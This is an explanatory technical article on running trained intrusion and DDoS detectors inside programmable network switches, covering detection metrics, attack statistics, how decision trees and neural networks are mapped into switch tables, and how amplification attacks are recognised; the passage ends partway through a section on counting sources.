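# Learned intrusion and DDoS detectors in programmable switches: reliability, drift and failure

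## What is a learned attack detector in a switch, and why put one there?

A network switch receives packets, the small units in which computers send data, and forwards each one through the port that leads towards its destination. The manufacturer fixes the processing steps in most switches, but the operator of a programmable switch can rewrite them, often in the language P4. Researchers have used this to move security functions into the switch, including small models trained on recorded traffic. Such a model, called a learned detector, labels each packet or flow as attack or benign. The switch can act on this verdict immediately, for instance by dropping the packet, without waiting for a server or a person.

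The attacks fall into two broad groups. An intrusion is an attempt to get into a system or misuse it, for example by scanning for open ports or sending a packet that exploits a software fault. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack aims only to make a service unavailable. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers take over many devices with malware and coordinate them to send more traffic than the target can process. In an amplification attack, the traffic comes from servers that return large replies to small forged requests.

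### The path of a packet

Suppose a reply from a DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, arrives at a programmable switch on its way to a customer. The switch's parser first splits the opening bytes of the packet into fields such as addresses, protocol, ports and length. Singh, Acharya and Kwon (2025) point out in *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* that the parser fetches slices of a given length from a given position, so it cannot handle a format like HTTP, the protocol of the web, whose fields are optional and can change order. Encryption hides much of the rest of the packet. A detector in the switch therefore works mainly from packet headers, sizes and arrival times.

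The fields then pass through a series of stages, each with some memory and a few simple arithmetic units. The stages hold match-action tables, which are lookup tables that match a field or a stored value and trigger an action. For example, one table matches the destination address, and its action sets the output port. For detection, another stage hashes the five values that identify the flow (source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol) into a short number. This hash gives a position in the registers, the memory cells that keep their contents from one packet to the next. At that position, the switch adds one to the flow's packet count and the packet's length to the flow's byte total.

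Later tables match on these updated values and produce the verdict. Such tables can hold a trained model. A decision tree, for example, is equivalent to a list of value ranges, each with a label. If the verdict is benign, the deparser reassembles the packet, which then waits in its port's output queue until the link is free. The switch can discard a packet classified as an attack before it joins the queue.

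When a switch drops a packet, it saves capacity on the outgoing link, but the packet has already used capacity on the incoming one. A switch at the customer's site is therefore of little use once a flood has filled the line leading to it, and a detector for large floods has to sit upstream, in the provider's network.

All of this has to happen at line rate, the full speed of the ports. A 100 Gbps port filled with the smallest Ethernet packets delivers about 149 million of them a second, or one every 6.7 nanoseconds. Each packet spends longer than that inside the switch, but the stages work on different packets at the same time, so a new one can enter every few nanoseconds. To run this fast, the hardware has to be simple. Standard P4 hardware offers bit manipulation and basic arithmetic but no native floating-point numbers. Within those limits, it processes packets on the order of 100 times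 faster than a typical CPU, according to Singh and colleagues.

The parser, tables, registers and queues make up the data plane. The control plane is slower software that runs on an ordinary processor in the switch or on a central controller. It installs the tables, reads the counters and changes entries when the operator changes a policy. Most packets never reach the control plane, and sending them there would almost certainly create a bottleneck. Engineers also train the detector outside the data plane, on a server. The control plane then installs the trained model, and the data plane applies it to each packet.

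### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The usual measures of a detector all come from four counts. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Labelled as attack | Labelled as benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack flows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign flows | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of attack items that the detector labels as attack: 90 of 100, or 90%.
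- The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it labels as attack: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of items labelled as attack that really are attack: 90 of 135, or about 67%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.77.

One in three of this detector's attack verdicts is wrong, even with a false positive rate of only 5%, because benign flows far outnumber attack flows. The base rate, the share of all items that are attacks, is 10% in the table. If it were lower, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall further. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, largely obscures these errors. It is 94.5% here, and a detector that labelled every flow as benign would still reach 90%.

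### How large the attacks are, and how long they last

Much of the public evidence on attack sizes comes from companies that sell DDoS protection, such as Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. For the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counted 23.2 million network-layer DDoS attacks, which flood a target with packets rather than web requests. Of these, 90.60% ended within 10 minutes and 96.62% stayed below 500 Mbps. Only 935, about one in 25,000, exceeded 1 Tbps. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026), the number of attacks above 1 Tbps fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, while attacks that were both shorter than 10 minutes and smaller than 1 Gbps rose by 208%.

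The best-known recent case is a flood that peaked at 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds. Sources disagree on its date. The Hacker News and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* give November 2025, while Arelion (2026), a backbone operator that also sells mitigation, gives December. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026) does not give a month, but it places the attack a few weeks before a campaign that began on 19 December and peaked at 24 Tbps. This timing rules out the attack being part of that campaign and fits November best, though the first days of December are possible.

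Most attacks last longer than thirty-five seconds. NETSCOUT, another vendor, found that only 3.1% of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026 lasted a minute or less, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). The average attack on Arelion's network lasted 8.9 minutes. IT Masters Mag's *Ataques DDoS de +1 Tbps se multiplicaron por seis* reports from Cloudflare's data that the share of attacks longer than three hours rose from 0.387% in the first quarter of 2026 to 0.828% in the second. The second-quarter share is about 109,000 of the roughly 13.2 million attacks Cloudflare counted.

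In the same half-year, NETSCOUT recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide and Cloudflare counted 23.2 million on its own network. The two companies evidently differ in what they observe or in what they count as one attack, so their statistics are not interchangeable. Both report that most attacks last minutes.

### The argument from latency

Cloudflare concludes from its figures that people have no practical chance to intervene, because an attack is over by the time an alert reaches an analyst. It adds that the after-effects of a short burst, such as unstable routing and application timeouts, can last for hours or days. Cloudflare's conclusion is hard to dispute for a 35-second flood, but for a ten-minute one it depends on how well the operator staffs its network at night. More than two million of the attacks in Cloudflare's half-year of data lasted ten minutes or longer. In either case, the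 conclusion supports automating the response, which does not require a switch.

Papers on detection in switches tend to stress verdicts that take less than a microsecond, a speed that is mostly wasted against floods. If a 35-second flood ran at a steady rate, an automatic system on a server that took three seconds to recognise it and install a filter would still stop more than 90% of it. Those three seconds would let through a lot of traffic, since a 31.4 Tbps flood brings almost 4 terabytes each second. Even so, cutting the response time from minutes to seconds matters far more than cutting it from a millisecond to a microsecond, which changes almost nothing.

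Recognising an attack can also take longer than passing a packet through the pipeline. Many detectors use stateful features, which the switch computes over several packets of a flow. A detector that needs the first ten packets has to wait for the tenth, and one that counts over a one-second window has to wait a second, whatever chip it runs on.

Latency matters more in two other situations. An exploit may take only a few packets, so a server that inspects copies of the traffic may not detect it until the originals have reached the target. A server placed directly in the path also delays every benign packet, which matters for services that need short response times. Low latency is therefore a better reason to detect intrusions in the switch than to detect the record floods usually cited alongside this argument.

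### The argument from volume

Every packet that crosses the switch already passes through its tables, so inspecting traffic there requires neither a copy of it nor a separate machine that can handle the full load. Servers can also handle large volumes, but it takes many of them. The 31.4 Tbps flood would have filled 314 ports of 100 Gbps each.

High packet rates can exhaust firewalls and load balancers before the link is full, according to NETSCOUT findings reported by Help Net Security. Where protective measures were missing, attacks of billions of packets per second have overwhelmed individual line cards, the router components that hold the ports. When a card stops forwarding packets, customers who weren't attacked can also lose their connection.

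Cost is another reason to put a detector in a switch. Singh and colleagues put the price of an industrial-scale switch at $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $1 million to $10 million for the proprietary hardware in a traditional scrubbing centre, a facility that filters diverted traffic. These figures are rough, and a scrubbing centre can examine traffic in ways that a switch pipeline cannot. Still, an operator that already has programmable switches in the path can use them to do a first inspection of all its traffic at little extra cost.

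Cloudflare's figures also give a reason not to do all the detection in the switch. An attack below 500 Mbps takes up less than half a percent of a 100 Gbps port, and an ordinary server can easily examine that much traffic. The harder task is finding the attack among the rest of the network's traffic. This favours having the switch screen all packets and a server examine the suspicious ones. POSEIDON, a defence system that Singh and colleagues survey, splits its functions between P4 switches and general-purpose servers in this way.

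### Servers with samples, switches without learning

Cloudflare's defence against very large floods is evidence that servers can detect and block them without relying on programmable switches. In mid-May 2025 the company blocked an attack of 7.3 Tbps, which Yoachimik (2025), in *Defending the Internet*, called the largest recorded up to then. According to SecurityBrief US, servers sample the arriving packets, and a program examines the samples with hand-written rules and derives several candidate fingerprints, looking for the one that blocks the most attack traffic with the least effect on legitimate traffic. Once a fingerprint passes a preset threshold, the system automatically installs a drop rule on the servers, then removes it when the attack ends. Few operators could do this at the same scale, because Cloudflare spreads the load over more than 330 cities and 500 Tbps of capacity.

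Sampling works well for detecting floods. If a server receives one packet in 1,000, a 500 Mbps flood of 1,000-byte packets still yields about 62 samples a second, enough to show a pattern. But a flow of ten packets has only a 1% chance of leaving a sample. Catching a short intrusion or computing features for each flow requires all the packets, so the switch has a real advantage for these tasks.

A second alternative is to detect attacks in the switch without machine learning. Singh and colleagues list several systems that do this. HashPipe finds the heaviest flows with a pipeline of hash tables. INDDoS estimates the number of different flows to each destination and flags a host with very many as a likely victim. Jaqen detects and mitigates a wide range of volumetric attacks inside an Internet provider's network. All three have the same access to traffic as a learned detector, so the arguments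 from latency and volume apply equally to them and don't justify using a trained model.

The case for a learned detector depends on the attacks that simple rules miss. A likely example is carpet bombing, in which attackers spread a flood over many addresses so that the traffic to each stays below the alarm threshold. It made up 4.54% of the attacks NETSCOUT observed in the first half of 2026. But a rule that adds up the traffic to the whole address block would also catch many of these attacks. A learned detector can combine packet sizes, timing and counts when no single value stands out. It also derives its cut-off points from labelled examples, so engineers don't have to set each one by hand. Testing the model against a well-tuned threshold rule, on the same traffic and with the same switch memory, would show whether these advantages justify the added complexity.

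### Raising an alarm or dropping traffic

How good a detector has to be depends on what happens when it labels a flow as an attack. The detector in the table mislabelled 45 benign flows this way. If it only raises alarms, an analyst checks 135 alarms and finds that a third are false. That wastes time, and with enough false alarms the analyst will stop checking, but the users behind the 45 flows notice nothing. If the switch drops the traffic instead, 45 legitimate connections fail, and it may take a complaint before anyone finds out why.

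Operators already treat detecting an attack and acting on it as separate decisions. Service providers applied mitigation to only 23.12% of the attacks NETSCOUT observed in the first half of 2026, and Help Net Security notes that broad blocking can disrupt customers when an attack spans many addresses. Milder responses include slowing traffic or diverting it for closer inspection. An operator can tolerate more false positives from a detector that triggers these responses than from one that blocks traffic outright.

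Waiting for a person to respond to an alarm, however, gives up the speed that was the reason for automating detection. Nobody will read the alarm in time to stop a 35-second flood. The shortest attacks therefore give operators a reason to let the switch drop traffic on its own, but that is also when a wrong verdict does the most damage.

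## How does a trained model run inside a switch?

Engineers work out a trained model's answers in advance and store them in the switch as table entries, and the switch looks up the right entry for each packet. They do this because a switch can't multiply freely or loop, as a server can. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. A decision tree needs only comparisons, but an ordinary program runs it by looping from one node to the next until it reaches a label.

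### Why an ordinary model does not fit

Most of the detectors described below run on Tofino, a family of programmable switch chips from Intel. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Brain-on-Switch* that each pipeline in the first generation, Tofino 1, has 12 stages, and that their basic arithmetic does not include multiplication, division or floating-point numbers. A packet passes through the stages in order, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than stages does not fit in one pass. The switch can send a packet back to the first stage, which is called recirculation, but the extra pass uses bandwidth inside the chip.

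A packet can also access each register only once as it passes through the pipeline. If one stage reads a stored value and later stages calculate a new one from it, the packet has already passed the register and cannot write the result back. An update must therefore be simple enough for a single stage to read, change and write the value in one operation. A stage can add a packet's length to a running total this way, but it cannot update the internal state of a neural network.

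Memory is also scarce. A Tofino 1 pipeline has 120 Mbit (15 megabytes) of ordinary memory, or about 10 Mbit per stage. It also has 6.2 Mbit of ternary memory, a more expensive type that can match patterns. The forwarding tables, the model's tables and the registers for every flow share this space, so a larger model leaves room for fewer flows.

Even a drastically simplified model can exceed these limits. N3IC, a detector for SmartNICs (network cards with their own processors), reduces all weights and intermediate values to single bits, so it can count matching bits instead of multiplying. According to Yan and colleagues, counting the ones in a 128-bit string would take 14 stages on a switch, two more than Tofino 1 has. One layer with 64 outputs needs 64 of these counts.

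### A decision tree as three tables

Trees suit the hardware better, because comparing a value with a threshold is close to what a match-action table already does. Some early designs used a separate set of tables for each level of the tree, so deeper trees needed more stages. One of them, pForest, reached a depth of only four. *IIsy* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) removed this limit by organising the tables by feature.

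The following small tree has two features, the UDP source port and the packet length. The thresholds are invented.

- If the port is 123 or lower, packets longer than 500 bytes are attacks and the rest are benign.
- If the port is between 124 and 1023, all packets are benign.
- If the port is 1024 or higher, packets longer than 1,200 bytes are attacks and the rest are benign.

The tree compares the port with two thresholds, 123 and 1023. These divide all possible ports into three ranges, and the first table gives each range a code.

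| UDP source port | Port code |
|---|---|
| 0–123 | 00 |
| 124–1023 | 01 |
| 1024–65535 | 10 |

The second table does the same for the two length thresholds.

| Packet length (bytes) | Length code |
|---|---|
| 0–500 | 00 |
| 501–1200 | 01 |
| 1201–65535 | 10 |

The final table has one row for every combination of codes. The mapping software fills in each row by following the tree for that combination and recording the label it reaches.

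| Port code | Length code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | benign |
| 00 | 01 | attack |
| 00 | 10 | attack |
| 01 | 00 | benign |
| 01 | 01 | benign |
| 01 | 10 | benign |
| 10 | 00 | benign |
| 10 | 01 | benign |
| 10 | 10 | attack |

Suppose a 1,400-byte packet arrives from port 53, which DNS servers use. The port table returns 00 and the length table returns 10. The final table labels that combination "attack", so the switch can drop the packet. A 1,250-byte packet from port 443, which web servers use, gets the same length code but port code 01, and the final table labels it benign.

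Neither feature table depends on the other's result, so both can sit in the same stage, with the final table in a later one. A deeper tree adds ranges and rows but no further steps. The conversion is exact, since the tables classify every combination of port and length as the original tree does. The drawback is that the final table can become very large, since five features with ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations.

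Zheng and colleagues tested a larger tree with five header-based features on a Tofino switch, using UNSW-NB15, a dataset of normal and attack traffic. The tree had an F1 score of 0.848 and took three stages, plus two for extracting the features and sending the packet. It used 2.5% as much memory as a standard forwarding program. Its latency was 33.6% of that program's, based on the clock cycles the compiler reported. With traffic on all 64 of its 100 Gbps ports, the switch forwarded as much as it did without a model. The tree stores nothing about individual flows, so the number of flows does not affect it.

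### What ranges cost in ternary memory

The port table above has three rows, but it needs more in the switch. Ternary memory stores patterns in which each bit is 0, 1 or "either". One pattern can therefore cover only a block of values whose size is a power of two and whose first value is a multiple of that size. The range 1024–65535 is not such a block, so the mapping software splits it into six blocks that are. In the table, x means "either".

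| Ports | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1024–2047 | 000001xxxxxxxxxx |
| 2048–4095 | 00001xxxxxxxxxxx |
| 4096–8191 | 0001xxxxxxxxxxxx |
| 8192–16383 | 001xxxxxxxxxxxxx |
| 16384–32767 | 01xxxxxxxxxxxxxx |
| 32768–65535 | 1xxxxxxxxxxxxxxx |

A range over a w-bit field needs at most 2w − 2 entries, or 30 for a 16-bit port. The range 1–65534 needs all 30, with 15 blocks of increasing size covering 1–32767 and 15 of decreasing size covering 32768–65534.

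Two tricks reduce the number of table entries. The first is to let ranges overlap, which works because ternary memory returns the matching entry with the highest priority. In the example, the port table needs 15 entries if the ranges are separate: five for 0–123, four for 124–1023 and six for the rest. With overlapping ranges it needs seven: the same five at the highest priority, then one for 0–1023 and one that matches every port. The second trick is to move a threshold. The range 0–500 takes seven entries, but 0–511 takes only one. This makes the tree approximate, because packets of 501 to 511 bytes may get a different verdict.

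Wide fields need the most table entries. A single range over a 32-bit byte count or time value can need up to 62 entries, so features computed over a whole flow use more ternary memory than ports do.

### From one tree to a forest

A random forest trains several trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote, which usually makes fewer errors than a single tree. Converting ten trees separately, with five features each, would take 50 feature tables. Zheng and colleagues use only five, because all the trees share one table per feature. Each row in a shared table returns a code for every tree. Each tree has its own final table, and a last step counts the votes.

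On UNSW-NB15, a forest of six trees using four features reached an F1 score of 92.6%, and one of 14 trees using six features reached 94.6%. A server model with 200 trees and 25 features scored about 99%. The gap comes entirely from training a forest small enough for the switch, not from the conversion.

Flowrest uses a random forest to classify flows rather than single packets. *Practical and General-Purpose Flow-Level Inference with Random Forests in Programmable Switches* (Akem, Bütün and colleagues, 2025) describes how the switch reserves a memory slot for each new flow and updates features such as the mean packet length and the shortest gap between packets. The forest runs on the flow's second, third or fourth packet, depending on the task. The switch stores the resulting class and applies it to every later packet of the flow. Meanwhile, the control plane copies the class into the forwarding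 table and frees the slot. Packets that arrive before the forest runs pass unclassified, which is harmless in a long flood but may let a short exploit through.

To fit on the chip, Flowrest shifts the binary form of large feature values, cuts off bits, and limits the number of leaves in each tree. Akem and colleagues measured the loss from these approximations by comparing the forest on the switch with a Python version, using the macro F1 score (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class). The two versions scored within two percentage points of each other on four of five datasets. On the fifth, where the task was to identify IoT devices from their traffic, the score fell from 81.0% in Python to 72.3% on the switch.

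All the switch results come from real Tofino hardware with 40 Gbps of background traffic. Flowrest reached a macro F1 score of 99.2% on one day of the CICIDS2017 dataset, where it only had to separate attacks from benign traffic. On ToN-IoT, which has nine kinds of attack as well as benign traffic, it reached only 60.5%. Three detectors that look at single packets scored between 30.9% and 44.7% on the same task. Flow features help on this task, but Flowrest still confuses many classes.

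Flowrest adds less than a microsecond of latency. Akem and colleagues calculated this from the compiler's clock cycles plus a 98-nanosecond offset they measured on the switch. The number of flows Flowrest can track at once depends on how many slots it has, and they considered between 4,096 and 65,536. In a simulation of campus traffic, 4,096 slots were enough to classify 99.4% of flows, because each flow occupied its slot only briefly. A flood of new flows would fill the slots much faster.

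### Deciding more than once

*An Efficient Design of Intelligent Network Data Plane* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents NetBeacon, which classifies a flow repeatedly, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th packet and so on, so that later decisions can correct early mistakes. Powers of two are convenient because averages require division, and a switch can divide by a power of two by shifting bits. More complex statistics, such as the standard deviation of packet lengths, remain estimates.

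Yan and colleagues point out that, under this schedule, a wrong verdict at packet 256 stands until packet 512, so mistakes made later in a flow last for more packets. NetBeacon also uses a simpler model that classifies each packet on its own. This model handles flows that NetBeacon predicts will be short, packets that arrive before the first decision, and flows for which no memory slot is free.

Later teams have compared NetBeacon with their own systems, and its scores vary widely. Akem and colleagues measured a macro F1 score of 98.6% on their one-day selection from CICIDS2017 and 44.0% on ToN-IoT. They limited NetBeacon to a single tree at each decision point because the published code did not show how to use more. Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues measured an F1 score of only 0.59 on CICIDS2017, but they used ten classes instead of two, so NetBeacon's scores on this dataset are hard to interpret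 without knowing the task.

Leo, a 2024 system by Jafri and colleagues, also uses a fixed set of flow features, but it arranges the tree differently in the tables to fit deeper trees into the switch. *SPLIDT* (Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2025), which ran its comparison on Tofino 1, reports that Leo's trees take 2,048 table entries up to a depth of seven, 8,192 at depth ten and 16,384 at depth eleven, whatever the dataset. This suggests that Leo reserves space for the largest tree of a given depth, while NetBeacon stores only the branches a tree actually has. With room for 100,000 flows, Leo's F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.86 across seven datasets. With room for a million, its trees shrank to a depth of three and its scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.63.

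### Splitting the tree to save registers

Parvez and colleagues show why it is worth using memory to track flows. On three datasets, models that saw only single packets peaked at F1 scores of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.59. These tasks had 19, 4 and 13 classes, which made them harder than separating attacks from benign traffic, and the third involved classifying traffic inside and outside virtual private networks (VPNs) rather than attacks. The scores therefore don't contradict the 0.848 that a tree using only header fields reached in IIsy.

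The number of flows that fit is harder to establish because the paper gives several limits. According to the main text, four registers per flow fill an entire Tofino 1 stage at about 65,000 flows. This is consistent with the chip's memory, since four 32-bit registers for each of 65,536 flows take 8.4 Mbit of the roughly 10 Mbit in a stage. A footnote citing NetBeacon and Leo gives limits of 100,000 flows with four features and 65,000 with six. However, the results list both systems at 500,000 flows with four features.

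The figures most likely describe different amounts of hardware. The first is for one stage, while the footnote seems to give the limits of complete systems as earlier work had configured them. For their results, Parvez and colleagues let each detector use all 12 stages and spread its registers over several of them. Storing four 32-bit features for 500,000 flows, or two for a million, takes 64 Mbit, about half the pipeline's ordinary memory. A switch also needs memory for its normal work, so the lower limits are safer for planning.

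SpliDT saves registers by splitting a decision tree into smaller trees. A flow starts with the first small tree, and the switch collects only the features that this tree needs. After a set number of packets, called a window, the current small tree selects the next one. The switch then recirculates a single packet to record the choice and clear the flow's registers, which it reuses for the next tree's features. For example, one tree with a depth of six consisted of six small trees in three layers. It used more than four features in total, but never more than four at a time.

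The table gives F1 scores for the five datasets that contain attacks, first with room for 100,000 flows and then for a million. Each flow count is the number of sets of registers that fit in the chip.

| Dataset (classes) | NetBeacon, 100,000 | Leo, 100,000 | SpliDT, 100,000 | NetBeacon, 1 million | Leo, 1 million | SpliDT, 1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIC-IoMT2024 (19) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
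| CIC-IoT2023 (4) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| CIC-IoT2023 (32) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| CIC-IDS2017 (10) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| CIC-IDS2018 (10) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

At 100,000 flows, SpliDT does best on all five datasets. At a million, it only matches NetBeacon on both versions of CIC-IoT2023. For these two datasets and CIC-IoMT2024, the search for the best design produced an undivided tree, so SpliDT's main idea of dividing the tree contributes nothing there at that scale. Storing features in 8 bits instead of 32 raises the capacity to four million flows but lowers accuracy by 14% on average.

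Recirculation uses little bandwidth. The highest average in the paper is 60 Mbps, out of 100 Gbps available for it. On the VPN dataset, SpliDT also took about as long as NetBeacon and Leo to reach a verdict.

The larger problem is deciding where a window ends. SpliDT divides each flow into equal windows, so the switch needs the flow's length before the flow ends. Some protocols designed for data centres, such as Homa and NDP, include it in their packet headers. Ordinary TCP and UDP don't, and Parvez and colleagues describe no fallback for them. Their training data came from recordings, in which software can count a flow's packets before dividing it. The accuracy figures therefore depend on information that a switch on the open internet would not have.

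An operator could fix the windows at, for example, eight packets each, but would then have to retrain and retest the model. With equal windows, unless the tree reaches a label early, it also can't label a flow until the flow ends, when there is nothing left to block. Parvez and colleagues add that an attacker could move the window boundaries by forging the announced length.

### Neural networks as lookup tables

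For a tree, someone must choose useful features that a switch can compute. A recurrent neural network can instead read a sequence of packets and learn which patterns matter. It keeps an internal state that each packet updates. Yan and colleagues built such a network for Tofino 1 in Brain-on-Switch.

The main simplification is to reduce every layer's output to a string of bits. A layer that receives 15 bits has only 32,768 possible inputs, so a server calculates the output for each one in advance, using the full-precision weights, and writes the results into a table. The switch looks up the results in this table and doesn't need the weights. The model is approximate because the outputs passed between layers are coarse. Each additional input bit doubles the size of the table, so the internal state has only five to nine bits, depending on the task.

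A packet can access a register only once, so it cannot read the network's state and then write back a new one. Brain-on-Switch instead stores a short code for each of the last seven packets, based on the packet's length and the time since the previous packet. When the next packet arrives, the switch reads all seven codes and runs the network from scratch over the eight packets, with the steps laid out one after another in the pipeline. It repeats this for each later packet, using the latest eight.

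Each run produces a score for every class, and the switch adds it to the flow's running totals. Finding the highest total is harder on a switch than on a server, so the switch uses another table to do it. An exact-match table for comparing three 4-bit numbers would need 4,096 entries. Yan and colleagues found a ternary encoding that needs n × m^(n−1) entries to compare n numbers of m bits, or 48 in this case.

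In tests on a Tofino 1 switch with 2,000 new flows per second, Brain-on-Switch reached macro F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.974 on four tasks. NetBeacon, as Yan and colleagues reproduced it, scored between 0.782 and 0.866. The Brain-on-Switch scores don't measure the switch's model alone, because the switch escalates up to about 5% of flows to a larger model on a server. Only one of the four tasks involves attacks. Its dataset, BOT-IoT, has four classes, all of them attacks or malicious activities such as scanning and keylogging. The 0.974 on this task shows that the system can tell these classes apart, but it doesn't measure false alarms on benign traffic.

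The network used 18% to 23% of the pipeline's ordinary memory and kept nearly the same accuracy on the real switch at up to 450,000 new flows per second. The often-quoted figure of 7.8 million comes from a simulation, in which the F1 score fell by as much as 11.6%. Packets that stay on the switch pass at line rate, while those that wait for the server's result can take up to two seconds under moderate load.

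*Pegasus* (2025) takes a more general approach to limiting table size. It builds networks from three operations. Partition splits the inputs into small groups, Map looks up a result for each group, and SumReduce adds the results. For a layer with four 8-bit inputs, a single table would need 2^32 rows, more than four billion. Two tables that each cover two inputs need 65,536 rows each, and the switch adds their outputs. For the weighted sums in a neural network, this gives the same answer as a single table, because grouping the terms differently doesn't change a sum. The switch can apply a non-linear function only after the sum is complete, which takes another lookup. Pegasus also keeps the tables small with "fuzzy matching", which doesn't require an input to match an entry exactly, so the output is approximate.

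Taurus, a 2022 design by Swamy and colleagues, avoids the conversion by changing the hardware. It adds a unit to the switch that applies the same operation to many values in parallel, which is what neural networks need. The neural network can then run on each packet without very large tables. Akem and colleagues object that operators would have to buy specialised hardware for every switch, on top of already expensive equipment.

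### The hardware after Tofino

The detectors that run on unmodified switches (IIsy, Flowrest, Brain-on-Switch and SpliDT) all have their main results on Tofino. Intel announced in early 2023 that it would stop developing new generations of the chip. Existing switches still work, and the second generation has 20 stages instead of 12, but an operator planning a network for the next ten years is unlikely to choose a product line without a successor.

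In 2025, Parvez and colleagues listed Broadcom's Trident, Xsight's X2 and NVIDIA's Spectrum-X among the alternative switches. Trident 5 includes a small neural network engine that analyses traffic at line rate, but the engine is fixed and offers less freedom in the choice of model. None of the four papers reports a detector running on any of these chips.

There is more evidence for SmartNICs, though at lower traffic volumes. N3IC ran its simplified neural network on one. The Netronome card that Yan and colleagues cite has two 40 Gbps ports, while a Tofino 1 switch handles 6.4 Tbps. According to Akem and colleagues, a SmartNIC costs about as much as a programmable switch but has one to four ports instead of 16 to 64. Parvez and colleagues estimate that AMD's Pensando card can hold roughly 40,000 to 64,000 flows with four features. That may be enough to protect one server, but not a provider's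 network.

Moving a detector between chips should be possible, since they all have match-action tables. Zheng and colleagues ported IIsy between Tofino and NetFPGA, a reprogrammable research board, mainly by changing the syntax of the generated code. Yan and colleagues expect their network to need only light adaptation. However, memory and logic ran out first on NetFPGA, while on Tofino it was usually the number of stages. A forest that fits one chip may therefore need fewer trees or features to fit another, so its accuracy and flow capacity on Tofino are only a rough guide to its performance elsewhere.

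## How does a switch recognise an amplification attack?

In an amplification attack, genuine servers flood the victim with replies that the victim never requested. A switch can filter by the ports and lengths typical of such replies, count how many servers send to one address, or check each reply against earlier requests. The last method gives the strongest evidence, but it only works if the requests pass through the same switch.

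### From a forged request to a flood

Services such as DNS use UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. A UDP server sends its reply to the source address in the request. UDP does not check whether that address is genuine, according to *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. An attack takes four steps.

1. The attacker sends a small request to a server and writes the victim's address in the source field.
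2. The server, now a reflector, has no way of knowing that the address is false and prepares a reply that is larger than the request.
3. The reflector sends this reply to the victim.
4. The attacker does the same with many reflectors at once, until their replies fill the victim's link.

The attacker's own address never reaches the victim. All the packets come from real servers, and the victim may need some of those servers for its normal work.

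The amplification factor compares the payloads, which are the bytes a packet carries after its headers:

amplification factor = payload bytes in the reply / payload bytes in the request

CISA last revised its list of factors in December 2019. NETSCOUT's *DDoS Attack Vectors* is more recent.

| Protocol | Purpose | Factor (CISA) | Factor (NETSCOUT) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DNS | translates names into addresses | 28–54 | 160 |
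| NTP | sets clocks | 556.9 | 556.9 |
| CLDAP | looks up entries in a directory | 56–70 | 56.89 |
| memcached | stores frequently used data for websites | 10,000–51,000 | 51,200 |

The factor for DNS depends on which record the attacker requests, which probably explains why the two lists differ.

AWS's *UDP reflection attacks* gives the example of a 64-byte DNS request producing more than 3,400 bytes at the victim. An amplification factor of 54 gives exactly 3,456 bytes. A botnet sending one million of these requests a second would send 512 Mbps of payload and generate 27.6 Gbps of replies.

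On an Ethernet link, headers and the compulsory gaps between packets reduce the ratio from 54 to 28. With these included, the 64-byte request takes up 130 bytes. The reply is too long for one ordinary packet, so the server splits it into three fragments that take up 3,638 bytes in total. The attacker therefore uses 1.04 Gbps of capacity to send the victim 29.1 Gbps.

### Ports and packet lengths

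The simplest signals come from a single packet, so the switch needs no memory for them. A server sends replies from the port its service listens on: 53 for DNS, 123 for NTP, 389 for CLDAP and 11211 for memcached. CISA advises victims to set alarms for large UDP packets sent to high-numbered ports, which clients normally use as their own.

A limit based on source port and packet length works well for NTP. An ordinary NTP reply has a payload of 48 bytes, while the replies in a typical NTP flood have several hundred. Limiting packets longer than 300 bytes from port 123 would stop most of the flood and hardly affect normal clients, although authenticated NTP has longer replies and may need a higher threshold. Memcached is meant for use inside a data centre, so most operators can simply block its port at the network's edge.

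DNS amplification is much harder to recognise. Many domains use DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic signatures so that clients can verify an answer, and these signatures can make a legitimate reply longer than 1,000 bytes. Attackers request signed records because the replies are long. The resulting packets can have the same port, length and content as replies that a client requested.

In the DNS example, only the first of the three fragments contains the UDP header with the port numbers, so a table that matches on port 53 misses the other two, which hold 57% of the reply. A10 Networks' *How to Defend Against Amplified Reflection DDoS Attacks*, a vendor's guide, suggests dropping UDP fragments from the sources that send the most traffic. If one of those sources also answers the victim's own DNS requests, the victim loses the long replies from that source too, because a computer cannot rebuild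 a reply with a fragment missing. The switch could instead store the identification number shared by a packet's fragments, but this takes memory and fails when a later fragment arrives first.

A port rule must also account for direction. Bots can flood a DNS server with queries without using reflectors. In that case port 53 is the destination port and the packets are small, so a limit on large replies has no effect. A switch can read the bit in the DNS header that separates queries from replies, but this bit does not separate the bots' queries from those of real clients, so the server needs a different defence.

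### Many servers, one destination

A flood from thousands of reflectors also raises the number of sources that send to one address. To use this signal, the switch has to count distinct sources rather than packets, but it does not have enough memory to list them all.

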